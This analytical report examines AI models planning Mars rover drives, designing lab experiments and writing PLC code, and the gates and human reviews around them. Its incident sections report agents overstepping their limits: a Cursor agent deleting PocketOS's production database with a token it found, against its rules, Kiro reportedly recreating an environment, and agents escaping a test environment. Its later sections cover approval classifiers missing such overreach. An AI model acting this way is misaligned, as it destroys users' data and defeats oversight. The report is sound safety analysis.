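Perseverance is a car-sized rover that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built and operates for NASA. It landed on Mars in February 2021. It drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes that Claude had largely planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world.

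Nobody can steer a Mars rover live. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the distance from Earth to Mars as 362 million kilometres, which a radio signal takes about 20 minutes to cross. The second drive lasted two and a half hours, at an average of about 1.6 metres a minute. If the rover's camera had photographed a dangerous rock, the picture would have taken 20 minutes to reach Earth and a stop command another 20 to come back, and the rover would have gone about 66 metres further in that time. The delay changes as the planets move. At the average distance, which JPL gives as 225 million kilometres, a signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way, and the rover would have gone about 41 metres.

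For 28 years, rover teams have therefore planned and reviewed each drive in full before sending the plan to the rover. Human planners study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. A rover can get stuck permanently, as an earlier one, Spirit, did when it drove into soft sand in 2009.

AI-written plans are unusually easy to introduce on a Mars rover because JPL already reviewed every plan in full, and the rover has to wait for its plan whoever writes it. In a factory, a full review of every program can hold up production.

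JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving rovers. Claude used orbital images of Mars and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own waypoints. It also wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format NASA developed for earlier rovers.

The engineers then ran the commands through the rover's digital twin and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables (data a spacecraft reports about itself). JPL says this tested whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's position and predicted hazards along the route. Checking this many variables tests the rover very thoroughly, but it doesn't add detail to the map of the ground.

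The engineers changed little in Claude's plans. One stretch of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the rover drivers split the route there more finely than Claude had. A reviewer who had only the images from orbit might well have approved the original route, so it helps to give reviewers information that the model didn't have.

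Human drivers also planned the start of the second drive, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead, according to the map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*. JPL's statement that the AI created the route without input from human planners is therefore too strong for that day.

### What the rover still decided

Claude chose the waypoints, and the rover's navigation software planned the route between them without needing a signal from Earth. The software looks up to 15 metres ahead, compares possible paths and checks each wheel separately against the height of the ground, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). JPL's animation of the second drive, *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, shows the paths the software was comparing at each moment.

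Human operators limit those choices by marking "keep-in" and "keep-out" areas. The software may pick routes only inside the keep-in areas, which act as a bounds check on the rover's position. The rover could thus avoid a rock that Claude had missed without leaving the ground that people had approved. But the software can use only what is visible from the rover and can't plan far ahead, so a badly placed waypoint could still lead the rover towards a dead end.

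The rover had driven itself for more than 90% of its journey before Claude was involved. Claude took over some of the planners' work, but not the steering. The demonstration was therefore less dramatic than "AI drives on Mars" suggests, and also safer, because the system that reacts to obstacles was already well proven.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability, because a planner that failed on one drive in four would still complete two in a row 56% of the time. The drives were not especially long either. Perseverance had covered 411.7 metres in a single Martian day that June, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The likely benefit is saved staff time. The engineers estimate that Claude would halve the time they spend on route planning, though this is a forecast, not a measurement. Eight months after the drives, *Le rover Perseverance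 roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) still described AI route planning as a tool that NASA was testing.

### From a plate file to the robots

OpenAI and Ginkgo ran many more trials than NASA, with much less at stake. In a project that OpenAI announced in February 2026, GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. The aim was to make protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it each well contains. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in detail in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They all work or have worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, and the two companies paid for the project.

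Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs for the robots, and the researchers deliberately confined GPT-5 to writing structured files, each describing one 384-well plate. These files are tables of values, which are much easier to check than programs. Each file listed 78 mixtures, with four wells for each, and the remaining wells held controls and samples of known concentration.

A schema then checked the file. The researchers built it with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, and gave it three parts:

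- The plate part covers the layout and the number and position of the controls.
- The sample part checks that each mixture appears in the required number of wells.
- The reagent part compares the ingredients with the laboratory's inventory and their volumes with the permitted amounts.

Some designs failed validation against the schema, so the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that this validation came before any experiment ran, which makes the schema an execution gate. The schema checks only whether the laboratory can carry out a design, so it doesn't replace screening customers and experiments.

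After a file passed the schema check, ordinary code converted it into a run for Catalyst, Ginkgo's scheduling software. Each of Ginkgo's instruments, such as a liquid handler, an incubator or a plate reader, stands on its own cart. Catalyst coordinates the instruments, the robot arms and the track that carries plates between carts. The robots mixed the liquids, incubated the plates and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the results as a data file, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next round.

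Delays in the laboratory could change an experiment even when the file stayed the same. The plates were generally supposed to incubate for 20 hours, but some stayed in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. From the fourth round on, the researchers sent GPT-5 the actual incubation times, along with other details such as liquid-handling errors. Without the actual times, the model could have attributed an effect of longer incubation to the mixture.

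### The faults that the schema missed

Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of 480 plates after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 tried to change a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received more liquid than the specification allowed. The researchers added a rule to the schema to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5's code used the wrong factor to convert nanolitres into microlitres. Every well received only two of the variable ingredients and produced no protein.

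Two in 480 is about 0.4%, a good result for the chain as a whole. It is not GPT-5's error rate, because it leaves out the designs that the schema rejected. It also counts only the flaws that somebody noticed. A plate with no protein is obvious, but an error that cut the yield by a fifth could easily have been mistaken for a poor mixture.

A missed fault only wasted a plate, so Ginkgo could find gaps in its schema when they caused faults, then fix them. The operator of a chemical reactor can't build a gate that way, because a missed fault there could do far more damage.

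The project also tested review by a second language model. In the first three rounds, this model played the part of a senior scientist and criticised each design, and the researchers used its scores to choose which designs to run. Both high-scoring and low-scoring designs produced good mixtures. In the next two rounds, the researchers chose at random among the valid designs, and the cost kept falling. The comparison isn't clean, because other things changed between the rounds. Still, it gives no reason to rely on the critic, and the schema's fixed rules were more demonstrably useful.

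### Six rounds and what people changed

The project took six months and six rounds:

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Gave GPT-5 the results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
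| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and the cell extract; gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and a rival team's paper |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against experts' criteria |

The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best result another team had published, and it yielded 27% more protein per litre. Both costs cover the ingredients at the same unit prices, and both come from tests in small tubes. Ginkgo's staff carried out the tests behind the $422 figure by hand. The robots had found the mixture in 384-well plates, where it produced only about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there.

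It is hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the researchers gave the model new tools and the rival team's paper, and used better DNA and a better cell extract. They made these changes at about the same time and credit the combination. OpenAI notes that the result covers one protein and one production system. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, they detected nine, but only six at levels high enough to see with a standard laboratory method.

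The project's reported size varies. The results section of the paper gives 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, while the paper's discussion and OpenAI's announcement give about 36,000 on more than 580 plates. Neither account explains the gap. The larger count may include follow-up tests and repeated plates, but that is a guess. The rounds in the table add up to 480 plates but only 28,008 mixtures. 480 is the right denominator for the fault rate, because the researchers counted the two faulty plates among those 480.

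People did a lot of the work between rounds. The paper credits eight people with preparing, loading and unloading materials or doing manual experiments, and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Others made the cell extract, DNA and stock solutions. GPT-5 sometimes identified problems for staff to investigate. In the first round, it noted that identical wells on the same plate differed by more than 40%. Staff tested the solutions by hand and changed several, and the typical variation fell to 17%. A company that copies this arrangement should budget for such staff. OpenAI lists human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent handling among the project's limitations.

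### PLC code from a spreadsheet

Factory engineering has fewer published details. Surendran and K's *How Wipro PARI accelerates PLC code generation using Amazon Bedrock* is one of the fuller accounts, and is unusually specific for a vendor's success story. Wipro PARI, based in Pune, India, builds automation for manufacturers and has more than 1,300 employees. Surendran works for its parent company and K for ShellKode, a contractor on the project. They wrote the account with AWS, which sells the service that supplies the models and published the account on its blog.

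An engineer uploads a spreadsheet that lists the machine's states, such as "safety check", and the conditions for moving between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the spreadsheet into short structured statements, for example that the cooling pump starts when the temperature is above 80 °C and the pressure is below 5 bar. The model then writes the PLC program from these statements. Scripts and a second Claude model repair missing variables and wrong connections between states.

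Next, a validator applies five rules. Each state and each transition needs a unique name, each transition must lead to the right state, every state needs a way in, and the exits from a state must be mutually exclusive. These rules cover the program's structure, so a program that started the cooling pump at 90 °C instead of 80 °C could satisfy all five.

The programs passed 85% of the validation on average. Programs for simple tasks such as conveyor controls scored 100%, and those for complex tasks scored between 70% and 90%. Surendran and K also call the 85% "accuracy", which is misleading because it doesn't mean that 85% of the programs ran a machine correctly. The validator lists the remaining problems, and an engineer reviews the program and checks its safety before downloading the file for deployment.

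A code sample in the account shows what the engineer has to look for. According to the specification, a program in its safety-check state should move to an alarm state if the safety door is open or somebody presses the emergency button. The generated code lacks the brackets that would group those two conditions. It therefore signals the move whenever somebody presses the button, even if the program is in some other state. An alarm that comes too readily is the better way to be wrong, but the program doesn't do what the specification asks. (The sample comes from before the repair step, which may have corrected it.)

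Wipro PARI reports that a task which used to take three to four days now takes about ten minutes, and that the system has saved 5,000 hours of work. If each task saved three to four eight-hour days, that total corresponds to only about 160 to 210 tasks. It averages 25 hours for each of the company's 200 engineers. The ten minutes cover only producing the code. Surendran and K do not report how long the review takes, how many programs the engineers rejected or how many faults appeared later on the machines. Those figures would be much better evidence of how well the checks work than the time saved.

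Wipro PARI also plans to connect the system to Siemens software for direct deployment, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered PLC Code Generation for Industrial Automation* (2025). At present, an engineer has to retrieve the file and move it to the next program, which gives them a chance to stop before deploying the code. If the company automates that step, it should require explicit approval before deployment.

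### Wider use in 2026

Siemens tested its Eigen Engineering Agent with more than 100 companies in 19 countries before releasing it. Prism Systems in the United States used the agent to write, change and import PLC code. The Chinese company CASMT used it to configure devices and produce code and operator screens for a production line for electromechanical brakes. Siemens reports that the agent completes such work two to five times faster than people do by hand.

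Because the agent works inside the project, an engineer doesn't have to fetch a file, as one does at Wipro PARI. Siemens' *Industrial AI changes automation engineers work* says that when the electrical drawings and the project disagree, the agent "resolves or flags" the mismatches. If the agent flags a mismatch, an engineer decides which document is right. If the agent resolves it, the engineer may never learn of it, and the wire in the cabinet may match the drawing that the agent overruled. An owner should ask for a list of everything the agent resolved.

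The Siemens pilots show that many companies find such tools useful enough to try, and that engineers can fit a review step around them. They provide little evidence about safety. Suppose one in 200 generated programs had a serious fault that the engineer missed. If a company had used the agent for 20 programs, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them had such a fault, and the company could honestly praise the agent in a quotation for Siemens.

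Vendors occasionally mention failures, usually once they have a product that overcomes them. Schneider Electric's *Engineering at scale* (2025) reports that the company's early experiments with PLC code produced generic text that was unusable in real plants. Its current assistant draws on the company's own tested libraries, and human experts review and correct the output. Schneider Electric says the assistant cuts development time by 30 to 50%. This is a much smaller reduction than the one Wipro PARI claims, from days to minutes, but it is perhaps more realistic for a whole project.

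## Accident reports and the checks that failed

Some companies publish detailed accounts of their accidents. Those involving AI agents mostly concern cloud databases rather than physical machines, but they are relevant because similar plans, credentials and approvals also stand between a model and a fleet of heaters. Several outages unrelated to AI tested the same checks on a much larger scale.

### An old state file and a destroy command

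On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, was setting up a second website on AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he published under the name alexeyondata, describes what happened. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

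1. Grigorev had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the course platform. The agent ran the plan and apply steps, and Terraform began to build everything a second time.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run. Some duplicates already existed, so he told the agent to find and delete only those.
3. He then copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, so the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked it, and the old state file, which listed the real platform, replaced the current one.
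4. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run. Terraform destroyed the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. The deletion also removed its automatic backups. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a backup that he couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

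The command ran with auto-approve, so Terraform didn't ask for confirmation. Grigorev turned on AWS's deletion protection only afterwards. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and a program restores one every night and runs a query on it. Agents in his setup may no longer run Terraform commands or write files. He reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

Grigorev considers moving the state file to shared storage his most important change. That would have prevented the duplicates, but it helps less against a destroy command, because when one setup contains two projects, a correct state file lists both and the command deletes both. Keeping the projects separate, as the agent had suggested, would have protected them better.

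### A token that opened the whole account

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's database on 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

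Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. A separate staging environment offers little protection if the agent working in it can find a key to the real system. Isolation can also fail in environments built for testing AI. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had left their intended test environment in July.

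The agent had instructions not to guess, and not to run irreversible version-control commands unless the user asked. After the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken in a text that Crane calls a confession. Because the model wrote this text afterwards, it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, but it does show that the rules were available to the model and didn't stop it. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems the model connects to have to enforce the rules.

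The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware confirmed that Railway later recovered the data.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company's web dashboard delayed all such deletions by 48 hours, but its API made them immediately. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough. The gap was already known, because after another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour delay applied only to the dashboard.

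Railway now also applies the delay to the API and to backups. Crane had asked for a stricter check, a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. The delay is less disruptive, because legitimate scripts that delete volumes keep working. But it protects only owners who notice the deletion within two days, and it would not help with a command that opens a valve.

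Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but admits that it didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But Crane also has a point, because none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as changing web addresses.

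### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Amazon denies that AI caused an interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An AWS system was then down for 13 hours.

Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same problem could have happened with any tool or with manual work. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. The Stack reports that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

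These accounts are largely compatible. The role allowed Kiro to make the deletion, and according to the Financial Times, Kiro decided to make it. Amazon is right that a better-configured role would have stopped the deletion, whoever requested it. But the agent also mattered, because an engineer with the same permissions might well have looked for a less drastic repair.

The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

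Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, but The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. In March 2026, after outages in its retail business, Amazon also decided that senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). An internal note had listed such changes among the factors contributing to the outages. Fortune (2026) reports that somebody deleted this reference before the meeting on the outages, and that Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

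### A faulty audit tool at Facebook

A gate can also have the right rule and fail to apply it. On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected all of Facebook's data centres. It was meant only to assess the spare capacity of the backbone, the company's network between the data centres. Facebook (2021) explained that its systems audit such commands to prevent mistakes like this, but that a bug in the audit tool kept it from stopping the command.

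When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, the company had nothing to add. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tool judged the command harmless or failed to reach a decision. A gate that blocks by default would have prevented the outage only if the tool had failed to reach a decision.

Another protection made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run servers for DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numeric addresses computers use. A site that can't reach the data centres stops announcing itself to the rest of the internet, which is sensible when only that site has a fault. But the whole backbone was down, so every site withdrew at once, and nobody could find Facebook's servers even though they were still running.

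The engineers couldn't undo the command remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down, and many of their tools needed DNS. They had to travel to the data centres, where locks and hardened equipment slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

They also couldn't switch everything back on at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have endangered the electrical systems. Drills had prepared the staff for a gradual restart, but never for the loss of the entire backbone. Facebook promised more testing and drills and said it would look for ways to simulate such a loss, but announced no specific change to the audit tool. An owner who lets an agent change network settings should deliberately switch off the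 main network to test whether the emergency route still works.

### A validator that expected 21 values

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, it released a file of new detection rules that crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then the file had disabled millions of devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). Withdrawing it didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July to get about 99% of the Windows installations back online.

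CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between the definition of one type of rule, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for almost five months because the tests and the first four rules accepted anything in field 21, so the software never looked for the missing value. One of the new rules required a particular value there. The validator, a program that checks each file before release, was written on the assumption that all 21 values would exist, so it passed the file containing that rule. On customers' computers, the software tried to read the missing value from memory outside the list of 20 values, and Windows crashed.

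CrowdStrike released its software in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to the rule files, which the company treated as configuration. It sent them out partly because of "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and because earlier rules had worked. None of those earlier rules had used field 21, so their success was no evidence that a rule using it would work.

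| What missed the fault | What CrowdStrike changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| The build system didn't compare the number of fields with the number of values | It now compares them | In use from 27 July |
| The software read value 21 without checking that it existed | It now checks first | Added on 25 July; planned for older versions by 9 August |
| The validator assumed 21 values | It rejects rules that use more fields than the software supplies | Planned for 19 August |
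| Tests accepted anything in field 21 | Tests now try a particular value in every field | By 6 August |
| Staff tested a new type of rule once, but not each later rule | Every new rule gets its own test | By 6 August |
| All customers received the file together | Release in stages, with a waiting period at each; customers can choose when and where to install | By 6 August |

Any of the first five changes would probably have caught the fault before it crashed a customer's computer. Staged release would have limited the damage. It works best for faults like this one, which affected nearly every Windows computer that received the file, so a first batch of 100 computers would have been more than enough to reveal it.

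The validator checked the file against a description of the software instead of the software itself. A gate for machine programs can fail in the same way if it interprets a command differently from the controller. The remedy is to test the gate and the controller on the same files and compare the results.

### Beds that stayed hot

The AWS outage of October 2025 reached actuators in people's homes. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the system that keeps the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. One program writes plans for these addresses, and three copies of a second program apply them. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. The outage began when one copy's check was correct at the time but out of date by the time the copy applied its plan.

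On the night of 19 October, one copy of the automation that manages DynamoDB's addresses was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was current, but another copy then applied a newer one. The slow copy relied on its outdated check and overwrote the service's main address in Northern Virginia with its old plan. A clean-up step then deleted that plan, which removed every address for the service. The automation couldn't repair this, so staff had to fix it by hand. Because many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. The safest time to check that a plan is still current is immediately before each change.

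Eight Sleep sells mattress covers that heat and cool a bed, and a motorised base that raises it. During the outage, some beds kept heating at full power and others stayed in a sitting position, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. One woman had to unplug hers. The covers have their own buttons, but these also needed an internet connection, according to Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage*, so turning down the heat still depended on a working cloud service.

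Eight Sleep introduced a local fallback two days later, on 22 October. Its *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes a Backup Mode in which the owner's phone controls the bed directly by Bluetooth. The owner can switch the bed on and off, change the temperature and lower the base, but the bed won't start its bedtime schedule or adjust itself during the night. Eight Sleep began sending the firmware to three generations of the Pod, first to handle cloud outages and then lost Wi-Fi.

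Backup Mode is an improvement, though an off button that needs no network would be simpler. The bed activates Backup Mode automatically after five minutes without Wi-Fi. In a cloud outage, Eight Sleep's staff have to activate it, even though the same post calls the fallback automatic. An owner whose phone battery is dead may still have to unplug the bed to turn it off.

Less dramatic failures included Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers that users said had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). In the user forum thread *Is SmartThings having issues?* (2025), owners of SmartThings home-automation systems listed wall switches and a plug that no longer responded. One was puzzled that locally controlled devices had trouble too. The maker of an automatic cat litter box said that all its functions would keep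 working, but Tom's Guide reported that the box didn't clean itself, so disconnecting a device is a more reliable test than asking its maker.

### Why few reports of physical harm prove little

Web searches turned up no documented injury or plant damage caused by model-written PLC code or G-code. These searches did not cover firmware and were less thorough than going through the incident databases entry by entry. The closest case is a security laboratory's test in which people working with an AI model accidentally destroyed industrial controller hardware, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) concerns deliberate attacks rather than faulty code.

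The databases can contain only what somebody has made public. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* (2026), on the DataTalks.Club deletion, rests on two reports, one of them Grigorev's own post. If he had kept quiet, there would probably be no entry. The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise and label news stories, which can introduce errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The AI Incident Database also has an entry on the overheated beds, though a cloud outage caused the problem, not anything a model wrote. Counting entries can therefore overstate some kinds of harm and miss others.

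Accidents in plants are particularly hard to trace to a model. When an engineer copies code from a chatbot into a project, the PLC may hold no record of where it came from. An investigator looks for the faulty line and may never ask who or what wrote it, and the company has little reason to publish the answer. If there had been ten such accidents, each with a 5% chance of leading to a public report that mentioned AI, the chance of finding no such report would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

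The period of exposure is also short. For example, CODESYS's tools for downloading programs written by a model to a controller are only a few weeks old. An accident-free record means little unless it covers many uses. If *n* independent uses have caused no accident, the true accident rate per use could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, and nobody publishes the number of uses.

Authorities usually investigate fatal accidents at work and journalists write about them, so the lack of reports is some reason to doubt that model-written control code has already killed many people, but it is almost no evidence against damage to equipment such as pumps. Plants could easily improve the evidence by recording which model wrote each change, next to the name of the person who approved it.

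## How well people review what agents propose

Alexey Grigorev could have stopped the command that deleted his course platform, but he let it run because it seemed logical. The agencies that want a human in the loop in plants are counting on reviewers to stop such commands. Usage data and a few experiments give some idea of how often reviewers do this, though nearly all of the evidence comes from software development.

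### A million tool calls

The largest dataset, in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. Claude classified each call from its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example.

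Anthropic's staff checked some of Claude's classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, for example when the agent was moderating a message written by a person. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, a customer may review the agent's work later, in a system Anthropic can't see.

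Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. One small group of calls was about moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory, but Anthropic can't tell whether any container really moved. The 0.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to plants and laboratories. On a milling machine, for example, almost every cutting movement is irreversible.

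People were also less involved in the harder tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls for the simplest tasks as having human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may set more of the complex tasks.

Data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, support the second explanation. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving to monitoring, and that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest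 in this conclusion. The conclusion is reasonable for software, where a developer can usually undo an edit, but an operator who stops a milling machine after it hits a clamp can't undo the damage.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were harmless.

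To find out how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

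The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live database. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was removing the prompts. The decline during a session is harder to attribute to the setting, although testers who clicked through quickly may also have seen more prompts.

Academic studies also find weaknesses in human review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached. Rules they wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. The paper also cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled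 as model-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. This is a subtle form of over-reliance, because the developers were less careful than they had intended to be.

Some prompts leave out information that even an attentive reviewer would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports having both problems. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A prompt to "download program to PLC" would have the same defect, because it names the operation but doesn't show the line that changed.

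*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the facts a reviewer needs may not be in the action under review. Someone who approves closing a valve, and an hour later approves turning on a heater, may not realise that the heater is now warming a sealed vessel.

### Classifiers in place of prompts

Makers of coding agents have responded by giving most approvals to a second model. Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August 2026. Fixed rules first allow harmless operations such as reading files. The second model, a classifier, then decides whether to allow or block each remaining action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

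The classifier has a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks only what the first has flagged. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real tool calls, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the share of misses rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

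In the large experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. The testers rejected only six that it allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone.

OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have prompted the user 720 times. The reviewing model refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. Trębacz and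 colleagues warn that testers misled the model and that it does not guarantee security.

At Cursor, another maker of coding agents, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. During development, they looked for cases where the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked the same action four times, which usually meant that their instructions were vague. The gate on Duke's ion trap applies fixed limits, so it doesn't have this problem. A classifier is useful for actions that nobody can list in advance, but for a heater's set point, a bounds check takes less compute and is more predictable.

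All these figures come from companies reporting on their own products. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the category closest to a plant's control program.

### What automation engineers report

There is much less evidence from control engineering. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 practitioners about systems in which a language model looks up company documents before it answers. Most of the systems were still prototypes, and companies relied mainly on people to judge the systems' output. The practitioners ranked security, data protection and quality among their most important requirements.

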